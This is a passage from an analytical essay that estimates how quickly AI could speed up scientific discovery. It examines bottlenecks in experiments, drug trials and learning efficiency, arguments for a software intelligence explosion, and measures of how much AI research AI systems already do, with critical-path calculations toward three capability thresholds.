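Better AI lowers ν and c, but unless both reach zero, a project twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. Liang supposes that 10% of scientific work consists of insights that must come one after another, and the other 90% is routine. If AI cut the routine part to almost nothing, research would run about 10 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.1).

The 90% is an assumption. At 80% the limit would be 5, and at 95% it would be 20. The limit also holds only while insights arrive at human speed. Liang accepts that an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could compress a year of successive insights into a few days. People would then no longer set the pace, and the remaining delays would come from checks and experiments. Liang leaves physical experiments out of the model and treats the time they take as an additional delay. The novelty bottleneck is therefore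 a reasonable account only of research that people direct.

### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has worked as a biologist, predicts that powerful AI will deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. He describes such AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says that what intelligence can do is limited by the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and procedures such as those for clinical trials, and the laws of physics.

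Despite these limits, Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks most progress in biology depends on very few discoveries. Perhaps one major discovery is made each year, usually a new way to measure or alter cells, and together these account for more than half of all progress. He believes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of these discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Successful projects also often started small, with little money or support.

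This evidence is suggestive at best. People who make several major discoveries may also have better laboratories than their colleagues. The path from CRISPR to gene editing looks obvious in hindsight, and some of the 25 years may have been spent on experiments that had to come first.

Amodei's answer to why the speed-up would not be a hundredfold is more useful for an estimate. He thinks that experiments have a fixed delay, and that researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. Many lines of research could run side by side, however. He is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. His forecast holds only if

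steps that depend on one another × time per step ≤ five to ten years

Amodei allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well. If each step takes a year, five steps in a row fit into five years and ten fit into ten. His forecast would then hold only if the next century of biology contained no essential chain of steps longer than that. He judges that many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of each other, but he doesn't estimate how many, and the forecast depends on that number. If each step took three months, 20 to 40 would fit in a row, and it is much easier to believe that no essential chain is longer than that.

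*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, argues that Amodei is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, and expects AI to find ways round many of them over time, for instance by developing cell tests to replace animal tests. According to Techno-Science, he extended the prediction to scientific and economic progress in general in January 2026. That wider claim needs its own evidence, because his argument about a few decisive tools was specific to biology. He also has a commercial interest in the prediction, since his company sells AI.

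### A simulation of test time

Luuk built a simulation in which a program searches for productive hypotheses by testing them one at a time. There are 100 hypotheses that might be productive, hidden among 900 that never are. The program starts with a tenth of the 100 already confirmed, and it can test some of the others only after confirming the ones they build on. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital case and 100 units in the physical case, however intelligent the program is. No program can therefore finish in less than

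minimum time = confirmations needed × time per test

A program that always picked the best available hypothesis took an average of 9.4 units in the digital case and 902 in the physical case, or about nine tests in each. In the physical case, an ordinary program, which picked the best hypothesis 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random, took 8,753 units, and one that picked the best 90% of the time took 979. Raising the rate from 10% to 90% made the search nearly nine times as fast, and raising it to 100% cut the time by another 8%.

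Luuk made physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones, and nothing in the model can shorten them, so the 96-fold gap between 902 and 9.4 is not evidence about real laboratories. The physical case also had more complicated interactions between hypotheses. The useful finding is that a system that rarely wastes a test gains almost nothing from choosing tests even better, so it has to change the tests themselves to go much faster.

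A very intelligent system might design a test that settles several questions at once, find a faster substitute, or work out the answer from theory. The simulation rules this out by fixing the time each test takes, which Luuk calls its "strongest structural commitment". Luuk correctly replies that a new method needs testing too, but researchers only have to develop and check it once and can then use it many times. Suppose a new method takes 200 units of time to develop and check, and cuts each later test from 100 units to 10. A search that needs nine tests would then take 290 units instead of 900, and one that needs 1,000 tests would take 10,200 instead of 100,000.

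Theory is less likely to remove the need for tests. Luuk's example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012.

The assumption that hypotheses are tested one at a time is equally strong. The ordinary program's 8,753 units amount to about 88 tests, most of them wasted. A laboratory that tested every available hypothesis at once would waste money on the unproductive ones but lose no time to them. Luuk objects that running tests in parallel often does not shorten the decisive ones, and that it takes resources and permission. Both objections are sound for a trial that follows patients for years, but they carry less weight for quick, cheap tests. One automated system in Hebenstreit and colleagues' review, for example, isolates 2,000 colonies of microbes an hour.

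Progress can be slow even when tests are fast. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI systems attempt four machine-learning projects in which every experiment ran on a computer. Three failed, but not because the tests took too long. In one, the system treated a slow training run as an error and replaced the proposed method with a simpler one. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

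### How much shorter a drug trial could be

Clinical trials are the usual example of a test that intelligence cannot shorten. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. In a trial that compares deaths in two equal groups, a standard approximation is

deaths needed = 31.4 ÷ (ln h)²

where h is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. This number of deaths gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. A drug that cuts deaths by a fifth (h = 0.8) needs about 630 deaths, while one that halves them needs about 65. If a heart-failure trial has 250 deaths a year, the first drug takes two and a half years to test and the second takes three months. A system that found better drugs would therefore shorten the trials as well.

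Adding patients also shortens a trial. With ten times as many, the trial of the weaker drug would reach 630 deaths in three months instead of two and a half years. Much of a trial's length therefore comes from having too few patients, rather than from serial time.

The serial part is the time the drug takes to act, plus the time needed to see late harms. If a drug prevents deaths only after three years of treatment, a trial can't show this in one year, however many patients it enrolls. Covid-19 vaccines based on mRNA were easier to test because they worked well against an infection that was spreading quickly. Regulators approved them in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. His allowance of a year per drug seems optimistic for a chronic disease such as heart failure, where doctors also need to know whether the benefit lasts.

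### What Robin and Co-Scientist did

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that help researchers make biomedical discoveries. FutureHouse's Robin uses several AI agents to propose hypotheses and analyse the data from the experiments that follow. Google DeepMind (2026) says its system, Co-Scientist, generates hypotheses, debates them and improves them over several rounds.

Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. It suggested helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and picked drugs that might do this, including ripasudil, which doctors already use for another purpose. Ghareeb (2026) explains in *Robin* that the system's hypotheses were then tested in the laboratory. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* credits the system with all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the paper's main text. According to Clinical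 Laboratory International, human analysts who worked through the same raw data confirmed Robin's conclusions.

Co-Scientist's results come from three projects. In the first, it proposed new uses of approved drugs to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed the proposals and chose which to test, according to slides from Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026). The second project was on liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), and the third was on how bacteria pass genes to each other. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists how researchers checked each project's results.

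| Project | What the AI system did | What people did | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration (Robin) | chose the strategy and drugs, analysed the data | ran the laboratory tests, confirmed the analysis | human retinal cells |
| Leukaemia (Co-Scientist) | proposed new uses for approved drugs | selected proposals, ran the tests | cells in the laboratory |
| Liver fibrosis (Co-Scientist) | identified three targets and existing drugs for them | ran the tests | miniature livers grown from human cells |
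| Bacterial genes (Co-Scientist) | worked out a mechanism | had already discovered it, but not published it | the discoverers' own research |

None of this evidence comes from patients. The tests support the claim that ripasudil affects retinal cells, but not yet that it treats blindness. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and that both teams intend to always keep a scientist involved. *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, in The Scientist, reports FutureHouse's view that the finding was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo.

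The bacterial project is the clearest case of faster thinking. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that Co-Scientist independently deduced a mechanism that had taken people years to work out. But researchers could confirm the answer at once only because the discoverers had already done their experiments. If nobody had studied the mechanism, Co-Scientist's answer would have been a hypothesis that still needed testing.

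Both systems also proposed drugs that are already in use. Doctors know a good deal about the safety of these drugs, so part of the testing is already done. A system can therefore save time by choosing hypotheses that are quick to test. Luuk assumes a fixed test time, which leaves out this saving. Robin's other candidate, KL001, has never been used in humans (FutureHouse, 2025), so its safety testing would have to start from the beginning.

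Clinical Laboratory International reports that both papers call for closer links with automated laboratories. Google has since connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor, as described in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026). Co-Scientist designed a safe way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to them. This result is encouraging but does not prove that the method works.

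### How AlphaFold replaced experiments

AlphaFold went further than either system, because for many purposes biologists can use its prediction of a protein's shape instead of measuring the shape. Amodei regards it as a proof of principle for AI in biology, though he concedes it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

AlphaFold could predict protein shapes only because laboratories had spent decades determining them by experiment and depositing them in a public archive. It learned from many thousands of solved examples of the same problem. Few other questions in biology have such an archive. Cardiologists, for example, have run far fewer large trials of heart-failure drugs, and the trials differ in their patients, doses and measures of success, so a model trained on them would have little to learn from.

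Laboratories could build new archives much faster than that one, because the measurements do not depend on each other. If a model needs 10,000 measurements and each takes a week, one machine would need 192 years, while a thousand machines would need ten weeks. Self-driving laboratories do this kind of repetitive work well. The method is of little use where each measurement takes years, or where nobody knows yet what to measure.

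### The shortest cycle in each field

A research cycle runs from choosing a test to learning its result. The shortest possible cycle determines how many discoveries can build on one another in a given time, however many laboratories take part.

| Field | Shortest cycle | Cycles in a row in ten years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 hour | 88,000 | assumed, for checking a proof by computer |
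| Chemistry | 4.5 hours | 19,000 | one batch in the automated system that ran 688 experiments |
| Cell biology | 1 week | 520 | assumed; Amodei gives days to weeks |
| Drug trials | 9 months | 13 | Covid-19 vaccines |
| Ageing | 20 years | none | assumed; the process takes decades |

Most research is slower than this. Luuk estimates that making a new drug molecule takes days to weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. At five years per trial, two consecutive trials would take a decade.

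Faster thinking helps mathematics most, because the cycle there is so short that it hardly matters and progress depends on finding proofs and getting people to accept them. In chemistry, the number of laboratories is likely to matter more than the length of a cycle, since few discoveries need thousands of steps in a row. The two kinds of delay differ most in drug research, where a system could test a thousand drugs at once, given enough patients, but could use trial results to improve a drug only a few times a decade.

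How long an experiment on ageing takes depends on the question. Roughly one in ten 85-year-olds dies each year. In a trial with 5,000 of them, about 500 would die each year, so about 15 months would be enough to detect a drug that cuts deaths by a fifth. Researchers could also look for a blood marker that predicts lifespan, using samples that other studies stored decades ago, but this wouldn't show that a drug which improves the marker prolongs life. Finding out whether treatment from the age of 40 delays ageing would still take decades, because the people in the trial have to grow old first.

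## Allowing for AI that improves its own ability to learn

Today's models need 100 to 1,000 exposures to store a fact reliably, and they probably need far more practice than an apprentice to learn a skill. Both limits come from current learning methods, and AI systems might find better ones. In the most extreme case, AI systems could speed up their own improvement, causing a software intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider this plausible once AI can do all the work of AI research. They focus on software because a company can run a better training method on chips it already has, while new chips require factories.

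### Why learning might improve quickly

Davidson's argument in the Forethought essay starts from the fact that people learn from very little data. Transformer gives the example of driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its cars. The teenager also has years of experience of the physical world and a brain shaped by evolution, so 20 hours understates what people need. *Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about advanced AI, concludes that a shortage of data would delay developers only until they invented more efficient methods. That is true, but it leaves open how long that would take.

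Davidson argues that AI systems could look for better methods entirely inside a data centre, because the work consists of writing code, training models and measuring the results. A company can watch its own AI systems do this research, see where they fail, and design training tasks to correct the weakness. The experiments also don't need a growing supply of data, because researchers can reuse the same data.

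Finally, Davidson argues that a learning method carries over to new fields even though a trained network does not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned both games by the same method. Engineers developed the transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images, sound and robots. He therefore suggests developing a method on tasks such as coding and mathematics, testing it on very different ones, such as video games and accounting software, and repeating this until the method works on all of them. A few real-world tasks would serve as a further check.

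Davidson's examples support only part of the conclusion. They clearly show that one method can work in many fields, but only human learning also shows that a method can do so with little data in each. AlphaZero could play an enormous number of games against itself in both chess and Go, and transformers needed large new datasets for images and sound.

He sees four ways to reach human efficiency:

- better algorithms for training a model from scratch;
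- better learning from material in a model's input, which already takes far fewer examples than training does;
- synthetic data that stretch a small amount of real data;
- an entirely new approach, found by searching many possibilities in parallel.

Davidson is unsure whether the first would be enough by itself, but expects some combination to work.

Past rates of improvement give a rough idea of how long this would take. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every six months. The data needed may fall at a different rate, and for this they cite an analysis of Atari video games, in which the amount a system needed halved every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take 8 to 15 years. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast, it would take 10 to 18 months. Applying the Atari rate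 to language models is a guess, and Davidson says it is unclear how much their sample efficiency has improved.

### Two slowdowns that Davidson concedes

AI systems know today's machine learning thoroughly because people have written so much about it. They learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs as well as from the original paper. If an AI system invents something equally important, there will be no such material. A few papers by the inventor won't be enough while models still need many varied examples to learn an idea. The new system might therefore be worse at research with its own invention than its predecessor was with the transformer. Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax". Developers could reduce this disadvantage by having AI systems write many examples or by making models learn from fewer, but either would take time and computing power.

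The other slowdown comes from the quality of training data. Filtering out poor text and hiring better experts can't raise the data above the best human work. To go further, an AI system would have to make better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Davidson expects this to be possible but harder. Reinforcement learning already produces some data of this kind, and setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

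Davidson argues that progress would still accelerate despite both slowdowns. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) supplies a suitable test for this claim. It counts a "recursive gain" when a system helps build a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that four successive generations of AI would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to develop without a slowdown.

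| Type of slowdown | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Each generation takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| Each generation takes three extra months | 15 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| Times multiply by 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |

Davidson's claim is right if the handicap is the same proportion for every generation, as in the second row. If each generation needs a fixed extra period, progress still accelerates, but no generation can take less than three months. If the handicap doubles with each generation, progress stops accelerating.

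Davidson argues that the handicap should stay constant because every new technique starts without a body of human writing about it, whatever came before it. But later techniques may build on several earlier ones that also lack such writing, so the unfamiliar part of the field would grow. Checking the data may also get harder as they move further beyond what people can judge. But the paradigm tax would disappear once models could learn new ideas from a few examples. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Davidson would be surprised if the two slowdowns together more than doubled the length of the explosion. His best evidence is that progress has apparently not slowed in the many areas where training data are already close to the best human standard.

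### Doubts about new paradigms and physical tasks

Reed thinks even a very good automated researcher would be worse at finding new paradigms. He told Transformer that AI research draws on many skills that take experience to learn, including judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running very large computer clusters. Much of that experience is unrecorded, as in most jobs.

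Davidson partly agrees. He accepts that missing data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are plenty of examples of code but few of good research judgement. He and Reed disagree mostly about what happens once AI systems match human researchers. Davidson expects the systems to find efficient learning methods quickly, while Reed expects the search to remain slow.

Other critics doubt that a method developed on digital tasks would work on physical ones. Transformer describes their objection as a catch-22, in which models can't create realistic practice data for messy situations until they understand those situations, and can't understand them without the data. The critics point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades, partly because safety limits how fast developers can try out changes, whereas AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone.

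The objection is weaker against a method that learns from a few demonstrations, since it wouldn't need millions of failures. But researchers would first have to show that the method worked on physical tasks. A system that learns accounting software from ten examples might still need thousands to learn how a catheter feels against a vessel wall, because the important signals there are forces, which the software never produced. Testing this on models of blood vessels would take weeks or months, not decades. If the method failed, the researchers would have to change it and test it again, only as fast as the physical work allowed.

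### How much AI research AI systems already do

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

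Anthropic derived the figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The 26% is also a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude helps with much of the rest too, so the real gain could be larger, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint.

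OpenAI's spending on coding agents for its median researcher also rose quickly, from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. The company must think the agents are worth the money, but spending alone doesn't show that they produce new ideas.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly. The team took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about how language models take on personas, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, additional computing for experiments, and full web access. The researchers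 who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale.

Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents had handled the engineering without help, including literature reviews, broken servers and hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected errors that the agents couldn't fix. The agents failed at the research itself:

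- They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats rather than changing direction. None of about fifteen rounds of self-review recommended acceptance.
- They left more than half of their model budgets unspent, although their papers fell short of their own standards.

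A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults. These weaknesses fit Reed's prediction, since a new paradigm needs researchers who persist with an ambitious idea and recognise when to start over. But the evidence is limited. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers also had their own approach to the question. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, might do better. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score.

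Agents are better suited to improving a known score, but the results there are mixed too. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let them spend up to $10,000, but they made only small further improvements. The task is also hard for people. METR estimates, very roughly, that each 1% improvement takes them 16 hours and costs $2,500, so $10,000 would buy only about 4%. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit.

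Some evidence on research judgement is more favourable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But choosing well at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project, which may explain why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did so badly.

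### Whether the improvement would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Progress sustains itself if

return to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

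The return to research is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have tripled each year, which makes the return 1. They put the last term at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score. Each extra point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive increases of 9%, one for each point, multiply productivity by about four. At 9%, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for about 2.4% in total. AI therefore speeds up progress, but the effect dies away.

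The conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. But a recent rise may not show in an average over 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each would have raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold.

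The threshold depends on how fast training efficiency has grown, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely differing estimates of that growth. Their other figures stay the same throughout the table.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

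With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A fixed stock of chips raises the required gain. Some software improvements pay off only in larger training runs, and Davidson suggests that progress might be half as fast if companies stopped increasing the computing they use for training. That would halve the return to research and double the required gain to about 31%. He accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. His optimism is about data, so he could still be wrong about the outcome if computing is scarce.

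Acceleration could also be brief. If training consists of two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them free, training becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving until AI can help with the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They also consider it plausible that agents will become excellent at tuning existing methods without discovering how to make models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. A model could then become much cheaper to train but still need as many recordings of a surgeon as before. But a system built for tuning might also come across a much more efficient learning method.

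### Which stages would take less time

Better learning methods would shorten the stages in which a system learns what people already know, but they would do much less to shorten the stages in which new evidence is produced or tested.

| Stage | Effect of better learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing published work | large | ten readings of the scholarly record take 57 days, while 100 take 1.6 years |
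| Learning rare skills | large | 20 specialists can record ten years of experience in six months, but need 17 years to record 333 |
| Recovering lost results | little | someone still has to repeat the experiment |
| Getting company secrets | little | the owner still has to agree |
| Checking claims | some | AI reviewers may improve, but experts still have to accept the result |
| Running drug trials | almost none | a drug that acts after three years still needs a trial of at least three years |

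The time saved on rare skills depends on when the better method arrives, but recording can start before then. Suppose that today's methods would need 333 years of experience in some speciality, that a new method would need ten, and that the new method is four years away. If 20 specialists start recording now, they will have recorded 80 years of experience when it arrives, and the system can start learning immediately. If they wait for the method before they start, they will then need six months to record the ten years of experience. If the method never arrives, they will have to keep recording for another 13 years after the first four.

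## Calculating the total time and comparing it with published forecasts

Some of the stages between today's systems and the three thresholds can run in parallel, while others need the results of earlier stages. The total time is the length of the critical path, which is the longest chain of stages that each depend on the one before. The tables below give times in years from the day a well-funded group starts every stage that doesn't depend on another.

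### Time to the specialist threshold

Developers can train a model on papers while leading experts produce the examples for later training. Only the final training, and the test against specialists, has to wait for both:

time = longer of (text preparation + reading) and (expert examples) + final training and testing

| Input, in years | Fast | Middle | Slow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining full texts and writing study versions | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | assumed |
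| Reading the scholarly record 10, 30 or 100 times | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.6 | number of exposures measured in small models, reading speed assumed |
| Collecting examples from leading experts | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | assumed |
| Final training and testing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | assumed |
| Total | 0.75 | 2 | 4 | |

Reading time doesn't affect any of the three totals. Even in the slow column, preparing and reading the texts takes 2.6 years, while the experts need three years. A developer who bought ten times as many chips would finish the reading sooner but still have to wait for the experts.

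The estimates in the table hold only if present training methods will work in every field once the examples exist. The best model passed only about one in nine of the tax assignments described earlier. If more examples from tax accountants do not fix that, reaching the threshold will require a better method, and none of the rows includes time to develop one.

### Time to the collective threshold

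Teams can also collect unwritten knowledge by recording surgeons, looking for lost results and negotiating with companies at the same time, so the slowest of these efforts determines how long the collection takes. The last items to arrive still need checking, but teams can do this during the final training.

| Input, in years | Fast | Middle | Slow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the specialist threshold | 0.75 | 2 | 4 | from the table above |
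| Recording skills that many people share | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | assumed |
| Learning skills that few people have | 1 | 4 | 10 | assumed |
| Recovering unreported failures | 1 | 3 | 10 | assumed |
| Buying secrets from companies willing to sell | 1 | 3 | 8 | assumed |
| Checking the last items | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | assumed; the slow value is a five-year drug trial |
| Total | 1.5 | 6 | 15 | |

Nobody has measured any of the new inputs in this table, so the totals are no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate them. The totals also leave out companies that refuse to sell at any price.

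### Time to the discovery threshold

To discover more than all human researchers, an AI system needs good ideas and somewhere to test them. If its success rate is a half and people's is a tenth, as assumed earlier, it has to run a fifth as many experiments as the world does now. If AI systems direct 0.1% of experiments today, their share has to grow 200-fold, which takes 7.6 doublings.

| Input, in years | Fast | Middle | Slow | Status |
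|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system able to direct research in most fields | 1 | 4 | 15 | assumed |
| Running a fifth as many experiments as the world does | 1 | 7.6 | 15.3 | assumed; existing laboratories cooperate, or the AI share doubles every one or two years |
| First research cycle, including checks | 0.75 | 2 | 5 | fast value measured for Covid-19 vaccines, the others assumed |
| Total | 1.75 | 9.6 | 20.3 | |

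Laboratories can expand while developers are still improving the system, so the total is the longer of the first two rows plus the third.

The answer also depends on how one weighs findings from different fields. Suppose mathematics and computing supply a tenth of the world's findings. If AI systems made discoveries there at 20 times the human rate, and everywhere else at a fifth of it, their overall rate would be

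(0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 2.18 times the human rate

The machines would have passed the discovery threshold comfortably while cardiologists were still making five times as many discoveries about the heart as they were. Anyone who forecasts this threshold should say whether strength in one field can make up for weakness in another.

### Catching up with a growing stock

The totals for the first two thresholds count only what people know when the work begins. Experts go on learning in the meantime. For a company with a fixed capacity to interview and record them, the catch-up time t is given by

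t = T × e^(gt)

where T is the time it would need for the present stock, g is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. At 4% growth, a company that could collect today's knowledge in five years needs 6.5. One that could collect it in nine needs about 20. If T is more than 1 ÷ (e × g), or 9.2 years, the equation has no solution and the company never catches up. The slow estimate of 15 years is therefore out of date before it arrives, unless the company keeps adding interviewers and recorders.

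A similar calculation shows when AI systems will have discovered as much as people ever have. Let H be the stock of human discoveries at the moment when AI reaches m times the human rate. The human stock grows to He^(gt) after t years, which means that people add gHe^(gt) a year, and AI adds m times as much. Summing the AI's additions from the start to year t gives

AI discoveries = mH(e^(gt) − 1)

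They equal the human stock when

mH(e^(gt) − 1) = He^(gt)

Dividing both sides by H and collecting the terms in e^(gt) leaves e^(gt) = m ÷ (m − 1), and so

t = ln(m ÷ (m − 1)) ÷ g

| AI rate as a multiple of the human rate (m) | Years at 2% growth | Years at 4% | Years at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never | never |
| 1.1 | 120 | 60 | 48 |
| 2 | 35 | 17 | 14 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

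At m = 1, AI systems add as much knowledge each year as people do, so people keep their initial lead.

Faster human progress brings the date forward because m is a multiple of the human rate, so the AI's rate rises with it. If AI systems made a fixed number of discoveries a year, faster human progress would delay the date.

This is a far higher standard than surpassing human knowledge, because the formula compares who discovered what over all of history. Adding the time from this formula to the time needed to reach the discovery threshold gives a total of 4.4 years for the fast case (m = 10), 27 years for the middle case (m = 2), and 80 years for the slow case (m = 1.1).

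### Which input moves the answer most

The next table starts from the middle estimates and changes one input at a time.

| Total being estimated | Middle estimate | Input changed | With its fast value | With its slow value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist threshold | 2 years | reading | 2 | 2.6 |
| Specialist threshold | 2 years | expert examples | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Collective threshold | 6 years | checking | 4.5 | 9 |
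| Collective threshold | 6 years | rare skills | 5 | 12 |
| Discovery threshold | 9.6 years | capable system | 9.6 | 17 |
| Discovery threshold | 9.6 years | laboratories | 6 | 17.3 |
| AI discoveries equal the human stock, counted from the discovery threshold | 17 years | m, from 10 down to 1.1 | 2.6 | 60 |

The total time depends far more on the multiple m than on anything else, especially when m is close to 1. Raising m from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts the total by 15 years, while raising it from 10 to 11 cuts it by three months. An estimate that puts AI research "slightly ahead" of human research is therefore of little use for predicting when machines will have made most of the discoveries.

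The slowest source of unwritten knowledge determines how long it takes to reach the collective threshold. Cutting the time for rare skills to one year shortens the total by only one year, because lost results and company secrets still take three.

Checking is the input most likely to change quickly, at least in mathematics. In late November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the shorter version in about 210 hours instead of more than 48,000. Researchers have no comparable way to shorten the follow-up of patients in a heart-failure trial.

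### Common mistakes

The number of tokens a model reads is a poor measure of the knowledge it gains, and confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make. The example model could read the whole scholarly record in six days, but it would learn little from one reading, and many of the tokens repeat material from other papers. If 5,000 papers describe the same landmark trial, a model learns only one result from all those descriptions.

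People also mistakenly add up stages that overlap. The six middle inputs for the collective threshold total 15.5 years, but the critical path is six years. Taking only the longest row is the opposite error, which gives four years and leaves out the checks.

Running more projects at once does not make each one faster. If a thousand copies of a system run a thousand five-year drug trials at once, each trial still takes five years. Dividing five years by a thousand would wrongly suggest that the copies could finish a single trial in about two days.

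Counting unchecked claims can also make the predicted time too short. Suppose AI systems publish twice as many claims a year as people establish findings, and 36% of those claims are true, new and worth having (the product of the invented percentages used earlier for OpenAI's manuscripts). The real value of m is then 2 × 0.36, or 0.72, and at that rate AI discoveries will never match the human stock. Someone who counted every claim would use m = 2 and predict a match in 17 years.

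### Turing and Lenat on putting knowledge in by hand

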